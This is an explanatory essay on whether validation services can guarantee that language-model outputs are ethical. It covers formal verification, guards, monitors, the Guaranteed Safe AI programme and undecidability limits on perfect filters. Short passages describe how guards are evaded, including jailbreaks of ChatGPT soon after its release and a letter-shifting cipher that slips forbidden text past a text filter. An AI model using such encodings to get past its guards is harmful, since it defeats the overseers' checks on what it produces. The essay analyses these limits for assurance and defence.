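# Can anyone prove that a language model's outputs are ethical? What validation services can promise

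## What a guarantee about a language model would have to say

A large language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text in reply. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, sell them as assistants that answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. Nobody writes the replies in advance, and an assistant that gives good advice to one user may give harmful advice to the next. Customers and regulators would like some assurance about what these systems will produce, and several suppliers offer it. AWS promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that a model's responses follow a customer's business rules (*Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, 2025). Shvetsova, Katalshov and Lee describe a program that sits between users and a model and filters out "harmful, biased, or unethical outputs"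 (*Innovative Guardrails for Generative AI*, 2025). Amer, Kinczel and Long argue that a general assurance of a perfect filter is impossible (*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, 2026). These claims could all be true, because they are about different things.

In an invented example, a frontier developer has an assistant that advises landlords and tenants. The developer asks a validation service, a third party that checks models or their outputs and reports a result, to certify that the assistant "behaves ethically". Part of that request can be written as rules, because the local law caps a deposit at two months' rent and forbids landlords to turn people away because of race, religion, disability or another protected characteristic. The rest is open-ended, since the developer also wants the assistant to be fair to both sides, respectful and not misleading. A tenant asks whether her landlord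 can keep the deposit because the carpet is worn, and the assistant replies, "Landlords may deduct the cost of damage." The reply breaks no rule and contains no falsehood, but it leaves out that ordinary wear does not count as damage, so she may give up money that is hers.

### From prompt to output

Models work in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Anthropic's *Glossary*, in the documentation for its model Claude, puts a token at roughly 3.5 characters of English. Given a prompt, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and has the model compute new probabilities. This repeats until the software draws an end-of-text marker or the reply reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities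 of its tokens, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) sets out.

Suppose the housing assistant is about to state the deposit cap, and the model gives "two" a probability of 0.98 and "three" a probability of 0.01. About one in a hundred replies that reach this point will tell the user that the cap is three months' rent, and that user is misinformed however accurate the other replies are.

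A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one. At zero it always picks the most probable token, which should make the replies to a prompt identical, but they often differ. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that at a temperature of 0.7 almost every repeat of a prompt gave a new answer, and that at zero the small model GPT-4o mini still produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines sent one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

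The cause was rounding. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chips add numbers. A different order gives slightly different sums, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. When Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant software so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 replies were the same. In a separate speed test, even the improved version took 42 seconds to do work that the standard software finished in 26. Repeatable output is therefore possible, but customers who use a model over the internet usually cannot count on it. Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature zero. According to the programming site Real Python, the company's models released after Claude Opus 4.6 reject any temperature other than 1.0, so callers cannot turn the randomness down.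 A validation service that asks the assistant the carpet question once and approves the reply has checked only that reply, and the next tenant who asks may get a different one.

### Why nobody can list the outputs

Could the service check every possible reply before the assistant goes on sale? With a vocabulary of *V* tokens there are *V*<sup>*L*</sup> different sequences of length *L*. *The African Language Tax* (2026), a comparison of the vocabularies behind thirteen model families and versions, covers sizes from about 100,000 to 250,000 tokens. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives an exact figure for two of that company's models: 201,088. For a reply of 100 tokens, a short paragraph, the count is

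201,088<sup>100</sup> ≈ 10<sup>530</sup>.

A machine reading a billion billion replies every second since the Big Bang would have read fewer than 10<sup>36</sup> of them. Most of the possible token sequences are gibberish, and some produce the same text from different tokens, but excluding those would still leave too many to check. If only ten tokens were plausible at each step, 10<sup>100</sup> replies would remain. Prompts vary just as freely, and the same OpenAI models accept up to 131,072 tokens of text at a time.

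Any guarantee about a model's general behaviour must cover outputs that nobody has looked at. It can be based on reasoning about all possible outputs at once or on inference from a sample.

### Proof and testing

Testing means running a system on a sample of inputs and looking at the results. Formal verification means proving mathematically that the system meets a specification on every input the proof covers. A specification is a requirement precise enough for a machine to check.

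Ordinary software shows the difference between testing and proof. Programmers look for crashes with fuzz tests, small programs that run a piece of code on machine-generated inputs. A fuzz test can run for years without trying an input that would cause a crash. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude turned such tests into proofs for 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs guarantee that the compiled test programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The guarantee covers only inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux.

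Nobody has to trust Claude for these proofs to count. The computer scientist Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, notes that a proof checker, a small program that is itself verified, rejects any invalid proof, so it does no harm if the language model makes things up while writing one. People still have to trust that the proved statement is the right one. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, writing for a company that sells verification, warn that a checked proof covers only its own model of the system and its own specification. For example, a library proved never to crash can still return the wrong answer. Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard work shifts to writing the model and the specification.

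The Anthropic proofs also concern conventional code, not what Claude writes to a user. Nazeri and colleagues consider existing verification techniques hard to apply to language models, because the models have so many possible inputs and outputs and their generation is random. A further obstacle for the housing assistant is that nobody has yet given the validation service a definition of "misleading" as exact as the one engineers can give for a crash.

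### Policies, guards and judges

A policy is the set of outputs that are forbidden, however someone describes it. A guard is a program that inspects an output and blocks it or lets it through. Amer and colleagues call a guard sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. (Researchers also use "sound" of a numerical bound that is never wrong under its stated assumptions.)

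Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a guard that blocks everything is sound. A housing assistant that refused every question would never mislead a tenant, but it would also leave her without the advice about ordinary wear. A buyer who hears that a guard never lets anything bad through should ask how much good output it blocks.

A guarantee also needs a judge to decide which outputs belong to the forbidden set. According to Nazeri and colleagues, the judge is usually a list of banned words, a classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories) or human moderators. In one experiment, they asked a small model from Meta which Python packages would help to hack a neighbour's Wi-Fi, and used a list of three tool names as the judge. One reply warned that such hacking is illegal and unethical, then named Scapy, a tool that engineers also use for everyday network work. The reply counted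 as harmful because Scapy was on the list. A reply that explained the break-in step by step without naming any of the three tools would have counted as harmless.

The statistics in that experiment are correct either way, but they measure how often the judge objects, not how often the model does harm. How much those two rates differ depends entirely on the judge. A housing service that relied on banned phrases would have the same problem. It would catch "no foreigners" in a draft advertisement but pass "ideal for a quiet professional couple", which may keep families with children away just as effectively.

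### What a validation service might sell

People use the word "certified" for at least three products, and the housing developer could buy any of them.

A per-output verdict is a pass or fail for one reply before anyone uses it. The assistant drafts an answer, the developer's software sends it to the service through an API (an interface that other software calls), and the tenant sees the answer only if it passes. AWS sells a rule checker that reports on individual replies, but AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* states that a result of "VALID" covers only the parts of the text that the customer's rules have variables for. The filter that Shvetsova and colleagues built also works reply by reply, but the evidence for it consists of averages. In their tests, it cut toxic content by 75% and successful injection attacks, in which someone plants instructions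 in the text given to a model, by 82%. These reductions are useful, but they do not prove that any single verdict is right, and a good deal still gets through.

A model certificate is a statement about how one version of a model behaves over a described range of prompts. For the housing assistant, it might read: "On questions like those tenants asked last spring, version 4 misstates the deposit cap in fewer than one reply in a thousand." Unlike a verdict, a certificate covers replies that nobody has read yet. It does not show whether a particular reply to a tenant is correct, and it lapses when the developer releases version 5.

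The service could also sell a process attestation, a statement that the developer followed stated procedures. For example, it might attest that housing lawyers read 2,000 test replies before release and that the developer corrected the faults they found. The attestation could be true even if the assistant later misleads tenants every day, because it describes the developer's conduct rather than the assistant's outputs. It may still be worth having as evidence of care and as a record of who is accountable.

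### Four questions to put to any guarantee

Amer and colleagues want anyone who proposes a safeguard to answer "What, precisely, is being assured?" and to distinguish proved guarantees from measured reliability and from untested expectation. For a language model, the answer has to state which property is assured, over which inputs, which judge decides whether it holds, and with what confidence. The table applies these four questions to the software proofs, the Wi-Fi experiment and the invented certificate for the deposit cap.

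| | No-crash proofs, Anthropic and Theorem | Wi-Fi experiment, Nazeri and colleagues | Deposit-cap certificate (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which property? | The program exits without a crash, memory error or failed check | The reply contains none of three tool names | The reply does not misstate the cap |
| Over which inputs? | Inputs under 64 MB at 239 entry points, on a modelled machine | One prompt, with replies of up to 128 tokens | Questions like those tenants asked last spring |
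| Which judge? | A proof checker, working from a written specification | A word list | A housing lawyer who reads each sampled reply |
| What confidence? | Proof | 95% confidence that no more than about 9% of replies fail | 95% confidence that fewer than one reply in 1,000 fails |

The percentages in the last row are confidence bounds, which are limits on the failure rate computed from a sample by a method with a known chance of being wrong. The 9% bound is high, even though the experiment found no bad replies in ordinary sampling, because it sampled only a few dozen replies.

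"The assistant behaves ethically" leaves all four questions unanswered. The service could answer them for the rule-like part of the request, roughly as in the deposit cap example. For "not misleading", it could describe the inputs and choose a sample size fairly easily, but defining the property and choosing a judge would be harder. Two experienced housing lawyers might disagree about the carpet reply, with one calling it accurate and the other calling it misleading. A very large sample would then give a precise estimate of how often one of those lawyers would call the assistant's replies misleading.

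### Four views of what is possible

Researchers and suppliers disagree about how much of this anyone can deliver. Some think developers can specify acceptable behaviour and prove that a system keeps to it, an approach that a research programme called Guaranteed Safe AI has taken furthest. Amer and colleagues argue that no general guarantee can exist. A guard can enforce particular policies perfectly, but if a model can produce any text, there are policies that no guard can enforce without error. Nazeri and colleagues are among those who treat failure as a probability to be measured and kept within stated bounds. Others would rely on qualified outsiders who have access to a developer's models, records and staff, and who issue a judgment under their own names.

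## The case for proving behaviour against a specification

The hope of proving that a machine will behave ethically is older than language models. It comes from machine ethics, the study of how machines should treat people. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) wanted robots to act only when a computer could prove the action permissible under a code chosen by people. They distrusted testing for this purpose because a robot can pass every trial and still do harm later. They used deontic logic, a formal language with symbols for what an agent ought to do, may do and must not do.

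### Two robots in intensive care

Human overseers first choose an ethical code. Bringsjord and colleagues take no side among ethical theories, so the code may be utilitarian, Kantian or a mixture. Engineers write the code as logical formulas and add others that describe the robot's setting, including the hospital's floor plan. Before the robot acts, a theorem prover searches for a proof that the action is permissible. If the software cannot determine whether it is, the robot waits while people decide.

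The worked example has two robots on a night shift. One looks after a patient on life support, and could switch it off to obtain organs for five other people. The other looks after a patient in severe pain, and could delay an expensive drug to save the hospital money. Bringsjord and colleagues wrote down four candidate codes, from a harsh one that requires both acts to a humane one, O\*, that forbids both. They also ranked the four possible outcomes. The proof that O\* leads to the best outcome is short:

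1. Under O\*, one robot ought to keep the life support running, and the other ought to give the drug on time.
2. Both robots do what they ought to do.
3. So the life support stays on and the drug arrives on time, which is the best outcome in the ranking.

No such proof exists for the other three codes. Bringsjord and colleagues ran the reasoning on a computer, and anyone with an ordinary theorem prover can repeat it. But they proved a fact about a set of formulas. Line 2 is an assumption, and people chose the ranking when they wrote the example. If they had ranked the worst outcome highest, the same software would have recommended the harsh code just as reliably.

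Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in their method. Standard deontic logic breaks down once somebody has done wrong. Suppose a surgeon ought to operate, ought to tell the patient so if she will operate, ought not to tell the patient so if she won't, and in fact does not operate. These statements are consistent, yet the logic derives from them that the surgeon both ought and ought not to tell the patient. Bringsjord and colleagues also worried about speed, since a realistic setting might need up to four million formulas. The method cannot be used where people cannot write down an ethical code, and they advised against using robots for life-or-death decisions in such cases.

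Their robots were also easier to prove things about than the housing assistant, because each faced a single choice between two named actions, while the assistant acts by writing sentences. Before a proof about the carpet reply could start, somebody would have to make the ethical judgment of whether "Landlords may deduct the cost of damage" counts as informing the tenant or misleading her.

### Doing only what comes with a proof

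Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, extended the idea from single robots to powerful AI in general. They worry that an adversary cleverer than its guards will look for the one case the testers missed. A proof covers every case within its scope. However intelligent a system becomes, they argue, "it can't do what's provably impossible". It also can't prove a falsehood, and people can check its proofs with little computation. One proof checker that can handle all of mainstream mathematics takes 300 lines of code.

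Under their plan, programs would come with machine-checkable proofs that they meet a specification, and chips would not run any program without one. Physical equipment would work the same way, so a DNA synthesiser would make a sequence, or a drone would take off, only after secure hardware had checked a proof that the action was safe. A malicious user could not get such a system to take a forbidden action, because the hardware would not carry it out.

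Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the proved systems "will generally not be neural networks", because the inner workings of language models look far too messy to verify. Language models would instead help to discover algorithms and write programs for people to use. The housing assistant is a neural network that talks to tenants directly. Under this plan, it could help develop software but would not be deployed to tenants, which matters a great deal to a company that sells language models. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds doubts that replacing neural networks with conventional software could compete, since such software will not match machine learning at what machine learning does best.

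### A world model, a specification and a verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a research programme. The paper has seventeen authors, including Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. They would like AI to become more reliable, as bridges did. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

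Their scheme has three components. A world model describes mathematically what happens in the world when the AI produces a given output. A safety specification states which of those effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate, open to audit, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. For an AI system *A*, a specification *S* and a world model *M*, a typical guarantee has the form

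P<sub>*M*</sub>(*A* violates *S*) ≤ ε,

where the subscript means "according to the world model". In the strongest case ε is zero, and the certificate is an ordinary proof.

Without a world model, a verifier can check only how outputs relate to inputs. For example, it can check that a reply states no deposit above two months' rent. Checking that the reply does not cost the tenant money that is hers requires a model of tenants, landlords and perhaps courts, because that requirement is about consequences.

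The guarantee then depends on how accurate the model is. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model has at most a probability *e* of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers *n* steps supports a probability of at least (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup> that the system behaves as specified in the real world. If *e* is one in a thousand, this minimum is about 90% over 100 steps and about 37% over 1,000, even though the proof has no flaw.

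They grade each component by how much safety it would bring. The table gives the two ends and one middle level of each scale.

| Component | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
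| Safety specification (0–7) | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for a limited property | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that make the system fail | 10: a guarantee with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Dalrymple and colleagues say that only verifiers at level 8 or above give strong guarantees. At level 8, the verifier can measure how much of the possible behaviour it has not yet covered, and at level 9 it gives an upper limit that the true probability of failure never exceeds. Standard test suites are at level 2. On the specification scale, the housing developer's deposit cap would be at level 3. "Be fair to both sides", written in English for another language model to interpret, would be at level 2, one level above a panel of people who judge by intuition.

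In one of their smaller examples, a company wants a language model to translate old software from the programming language C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to behave exactly like the old one and to be free of certain kinds of security flaw. The world model states which inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. The language model writes the translation, and the verifier accepts it only if it can show that the specification holds. Suppose the program computes the largest lawful deposit from the rent. A tester could compare the old and new versions on a thousand rents, while a proof would cover every rent the program accepts. Nobody would need to know how the language model arrived at the code.

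Dalrymple and colleagues are much less sure where to begin with chatbots. They consider requiring that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the recipient, so the world model would have to be very detailed. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but verifying this would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm. Engineers could substitute something easier to measure, but a system that optimises hard for the substitute may satisfy it and still do harm.

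### Objections and replies

Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool with about a million users. *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that advocates of verification promise too much. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and current tools cannot usefully verify a system that large. A verifier could simplify the task by ignoring the computer's rounding, but its conclusions would then not apply to the real model. Thinking Machines got 80 different replies to one prompt, which shows how much rounding can matter.

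Nora Ammann, one of the seventeen authors, largely agrees about the parameters but thinks the objection doesn't apply to the paper's proposal. Guaranteed Safe AI checks what a model proposes to do against a formal description of the world, and the model itself can remain a black box. This is a fair answer, but it narrows what a validation service could sell. A gate of this kind approves or rejects individual outputs. Certifying a whole version of the model would require testing or proofs about the neural network itself.

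Hatfield-Dodds also argues that a developer who uses a world model no longer has to show directly that the AI is safe, but has to show that the world model matches reality, which may be just as hard. The prime example is Tegmark and Omohundro's DNA synthesiser. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a sequence is safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since nobody yet knows what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Other critics cite the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers verified that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail, but no proof covered the landing.

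Ammann replies that a model can be sound without being exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct if the true figure is 20, and that may be all a safety proof needs. To screen a DNA sequence for dangerous viruses, it would be enough to check whether any protein it codes for could help a virus enter a human cell, and to refuse the sequence if so. This wouldn't require simulating a human body. Ammann admits that the test would also rule out some useful gene therapies.

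The reply succeeds where a cautious model still permits most of what people want to do. A DNA company might accept losing a few therapies. But a cautious model of a tenant would have to allow for her misreading almost any sentence, so a verifier that relied on it would keep the assistant sound only by blocking almost every reply. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least puts them where others can inspect them. This is an advantage for an auditor, though it does not make the assumptions true.

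Critics object most to the specification. A true statement or a genuine photograph can mislead when someone takes it out of context, and a chatbot's designer cannot know where a reply will end up or which reader's mind to model. Ammann answers that safety does not require a specification of everything people value. For a power grid, it may be enough to list the states the grid must never enter. If engineers pair an advanced AI controller with a simple backup, they have to prove only that the AI never puts the grid in a state from which the backup could not recover it. Ammann adds that a guarantee can be worth having without certainty, as when engineers prove a limit on the probability of failure.

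These answers suit grids and supply chains, and Ammann does not claim that they apply more widely. Ammann thinks natural language is so open a domain that formally specifying safety for it seems intractable, and that Guaranteed Safe AI is not a promising way to build safe chatbots. A leading advocate therefore agrees with the critics about chatbots, the case that matters most to the housing developer.

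Hatfield-Dodds, who was at the workshop where the 2024 paper took shape, still objects that advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when asked whether the method is feasible, but about the dangers of current and near-future AI when asked why it matters. Hatfield-Dodds wants to see a demonstration project, and adds that monitoring a system in operation would be pointless if anyone truly believed in the guarantee. But monitoring would still be useful, because the proof holds only if the world model is right, and a monitor can detect when it is not. The objection about switching domains is harder to answer, because most of the worry is about general-purpose models that work in natural language.

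### ARIA changes course

The largest attempt to demonstrate this approach is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme funded by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. Dalrymple led the programme from its start in 2024. It originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Success was supposed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", a verifier that checks what the AI proposes before anyone acts on it.

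In November 2025 ARIA stopped choosing a team for Technical Area 2 of the programme, which would have trained specialised AI to use the programme's verification tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, and that general-purpose models would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. Dalrymple adds that the selection would more likely than not have ended without a winner. The agency later dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, fast progress had also disproved the hypothesis that developers might keep high-risk AI from becoming openly available. Dalrymple moved to an advisory role, and Ammann became director.

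In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis published in May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and redirects the programme towards making society more resilient. ARIA had set aside £18 million to train specialised models. That money now funds open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and check proofs. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where Dalrymple's leading candidate in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

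ARIA changed course because AI learned to write proofs sooner than the programme had planned for, not because proofs had failed. But the new aim is to secure the software around powerful AI, and there is now less hope of making such AI answer to a gatekeeper. Ammann lists 39 possible applications, from compilers to vaccine supply chains, and none is a conversational assistant.

Ammann also points out that someone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe it is about the system they are using. A landlord who uses the housing assistant over the internet cannot see which program is answering. A third party with access to the developer's servers, such as a validation service, could check that the proof applies to the program running there. This would be useful even if the developer had written the proof.

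### What cheaper proofs change

Tegmark and Omohundro divided the work of producing a proven program into four steps: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, generating code that meets it, and proving that the code does so. In 2023 they regarded the last two steps as the hard ones and expected AI to take them over. They wanted people to stay in charge of the specification, with AI's help.

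Their forecast about proofs has held up well. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. The proof took 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians had been working together towards the same goal since 2024.

Software has seen a similar change. Formal verification was long "too expensive for almost everyone" (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). Claude has now written 180 million lines of proofs for the 123 libraries in Anthropic's project with Theorem. That is roughly 600,000 lines for each compiled program, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET (2026, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*). No team of human experts would have written that much for ordinary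 open-source code.

The project went so fast because the specifications were nearly ready. The libraries already had fuzz tests for crashes. According to OpenNET, software converted those tests automatically into formal statements, which Claude then proved. Along the way, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs, including one in the library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, conforms to RFC 1950, a published standard for its data format that long predates the project.

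Many software faults break unwritten rules for how a program should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with these "logic bugs", which rarely cause the kind of failure that automated tools detect. For example, a shop's website can apply the same discount twice and still run without an error. The carpet reply is the same sort of fault.

Specialists in verification have been making this point to newly enthusiastic programmers. Wayne teaches TLA+, a language for describing the design of complex systems. It can express the rule that no more than one traffic light at a junction is ever green, and software can then check a design against that rule. But as Wayne writes in *What TLA+ can and can't check* (2026), "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify!" Tolmach and Klaus describe how the head of Anthropic's coding product had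 Claude restate a software kit in formal terms and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They welcome the result but note that it does not show whether the code is correct. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but takes little comfort from hearing that a system is "formally verified", because people mean very different things by the phrase.

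Proofs that are easy to produce can still help people write a specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could propose specifications, criticise them and look for cases where two candidates give different results. Suppose one housing lawyer applies the two-month cap to "the deposit" and another applies it to "all money the landlord holds as security". The AI might produce the example of a tenant who pays a deposit of one and a half months' rent and a refundable pet bond of one month's rent, which the first wording allows and the second forbids. The lawyers, who may never have noticed that they disagreed, can then look up the law or ask a court.

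There may be no statute that defines "not misleading", and the lawyers may still disagree after seeing every example. Faster proofs would let each of them see what follows from their own definition, but the developer would still have to choose which one to adopt. The developer could reasonably commission a proof that its deposit calculator never returns more than two months' rent, whatever rent a tenant enters. That proof would not cover the sentences the assistant writes around the figure, or what they leave out about a worn carpet.

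## The case that no general guarantee can exist

A proof that the housing developer's calculator never returns more than two months' rent covers only that calculator. A validation service with many customers would prefer a tool that could check whether any given calculator keeps to the cap. Mathematicians worked out between the 1930s and the 1950s why nobody can build such a tool. Amer and colleagues apply the same reasoning to guards, the programs that inspect a model's outputs, and conclude that for some policies no perfect guard can exist.

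### Questions that no algorithm can settle

A yes-or-no question about strings of text is decidable if some algorithm always finishes with the right answer, whatever the string. "Does this text contain the words 'no foreigners'?" is decidable. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that the question of whether a program will ever stop is undecidable.

Suppose a program H answered Turing's question correctly for every program. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own text, then runs forever if H predicts that D will stop and stops if H predicts that D will run forever. H is wrong about D either way, so no such H can exist.

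The deposit tool fails for the same reason. For any program P, we can write a calculator that runs P, ignores its output, and then returns three months' rent. This calculator breaks the cap exactly when P stops, because if P runs forever, the calculator never returns anything. A tool that was right about every calculator would therefore show whether P stops, and no algorithm can do that for every P.

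In 1953 H. G. Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, if the property concerns what programs do and some programs have it while others don't. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length.

Rice's theorem allows proofs about particular programs. It rules out a tool that would work on every calculator anyone might write, including ones built to defeat it. Someone proving a single calculator correct can use the details of how it is written, as Claude did for the 123 software libraries.

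### A perfect guard needs a decidable policy

Amer and colleagues assume that the model can produce any finite string. Their main theorem is that an exact guard, one that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one, then exists if and only if the policy is decidable. Half of this is immediate, because an algorithm that decides the policy is itself an exact guard. The other half takes four steps:

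1. Suppose there is an exact guard. It sees the prompt and the output, and always finishes with a verdict.
2. Take any string. Try prompts and random choices one after another until the model produces that string. The search must end, because every string is a possible output.
3. Give the guard the string and the prompt that produced it. Its verdict is right, because the guard is exact.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together are an algorithm that settles, for every string, whether the policy forbids it. So the policy is decidable.

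If the policy is undecidable, every guard gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many strings. If a guard erred on only finitely many, a programmer could list those strings with the right verdicts and have the guard check the list first. The patched guard would then decide the policy, which is impossible. Correcting mistakes one at a time will therefore never produce a perfect guard, even if the guard is itself a language model. A guard that decides partly by chance will also be wrong at least half the time on some output.

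A sound guard never passes a forbidden output, so its only mistakes are blocking permitted ones. If the policy is undecidable, the guard must block infinitely many permitted outputs. Amer and colleagues caution against treating these mistakes as harmless, because a blocked output might have contained a warning that somebody needed.

No service can build a tool that certifies other companies' guards automatically and is right about every guard. If a policy forbids infinitely many strings, as even a simple list of banned phrases does, no algorithm can tell for every guard, from its code, whether it is sound. For any program P, one can build a guard that passes a string if P stops within as many steps as the string has characters, and blocks it otherwise. If P never stops, the guard blocks everything and is sound. If P does stop, the guard passes every string above a certain length, including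 some forbidden ones. An algorithm that could judge all such guards could therefore tell whether any program stops, which is known to be impossible. A service can still prove that particular guards are sound.

### Four kinds of policy

Under this theorem, whether a perfect guard is possible depends only on the policy. Whether a text contains a phrase from a banned list is decidable, and a very simple program can check this by reading the text once. Such a program can also account for some context, for instance by forbidding one word unless another immediately follows it.

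Truth is harder to check, even in arithmetic. A guard can easily check that two months' rent at £900 is £1,800, but it can't check every sentence about all whole numbers that involves both addition and multiplication. Kurt Gödel's work of 1931 implies that no machine can list all the true sentences of this kind, so no guard can block every false sentence of arithmetic and pass every true one. A model that produced only true sentences would leave out infinitely many truths. For sentences that use only addition, an algorithm can determine which are true.

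Suppose the assistant writes scripts for landlords' computers, and the policy forbids any script that deletes files. By Rice's theorem, no guard can read every possible script and always judge correctly whether it breaks the policy. Amer and colleagues prove a version of the theorem about a program's actions rather than its results, because a program can do harm without ever finishing. Running a harmful script for long enough will reveal the deletion, but running a script cannot in general show that it is safe, since it might delete a file at the next step.

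The last policy forbids messages that lead their reader to do something harmful. Amer and colleagues imagine a reader who follows any instructions exactly and has unlimited time and memory. Judging messages to such a reader is as hard as judging programs, so the policy is undecidable. They add that the result "is not a theorem about persuasion", because people do not follow instructions this way.

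The tenant with the worn carpet is not that ideal reader, and nobody has proved that "misleading" is undecidable. Nobody can prove it either way until someone specifies which replies count as misleading, and that definition might be decidable. For example, the developer could forbid any reply that contains the word "damage" but not "wear". A guard could enforce that rule perfectly, but a reply could satisfy it and still mislead the tenant.

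### Where the theorem does not apply

The assumption that any string is possible is partly realistic. According to *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026), the training that developers use to make models behave is "support-preserving", meaning it changes how probable outputs are without making any impossible. But real models stop at a maximum length, so the number of possible outputs is finite. A table with the right verdict for each output would be an exact guard, so such a guard exists in principle for any policy.

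Nobody could write out such a table, even for short replies. Amer and colleagues also prove that, for an undecidable policy, no algorithm can produce a correct guard for every length limit. Neither these facts nor the theorem shows that a particular system lacks a perfect guard that needs little compute.

Restricting the programs a model may write can help too. If every script must finish within a number of steps that the guard can compute from the script's text, the guard can run the script in isolation and check what it does. A policy against deleting files within the first million steps is also decidable, because the guard has to run only those steps.

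The theorem also gives no error rate. A guard may be wrong about infinitely many strings that no customer will ever receive. For any fixed pattern of use, some finite set of outputs makes up more than 99.9% of what the model produces. Whatever the policy, a guard that passes the permitted members of that set and blocks everything else is sound, and it wrongly blocks fewer than one in a thousand outputs. If the policy is undecidable, no single algorithm can build such a guard for every set of outputs, so people may have to find the right verdicts some other way. A low average error rate is little evidence of how well a guard will withstand an adversary who chooses prompts to get past it.

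Perfect enforcement is often possible for actions. Suppose the assistant can move money between accounts. A monitor can block every transfer above two months' rent without interfering with anything else. It only has to recognise the next action, not predict what a program will do. This works if somebody has listed the forbidden actions and the monitor can see and stop every action.

The advantage disappears if the harmful act is sending a text. Before the assistant emails a tenant, the monitor would have to judge the message, which is the same problem as the guard's. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend controlling an AI system's actions at its boundary over judging the text that requests them.

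### Forbidden text in code

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues had already applied Rice's theorem to outputs that describe programs. They acknowledged that the theorem "does not technically apply" to real computers, because their memory is finite, and added an argument that works for outputs of limited length.

Suppose a landlord asks the assistant to shift every letter of an advertisement three places along the alphabet. "No foreigners" becomes "qr iruhljqhuv", which the landlord can decode. Glukhov and colleagues argue that if the policy forbids the plain text, it should also forbid any coded version the recipient can decode. But the guard has no information about which codes the recipient knows. Any innocent sentence, such as "Bright two-bedroom flat near the station", stands for a forbidden one in some code. So if the policy forbids anything, a guard that must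 account for every code has to block everything.

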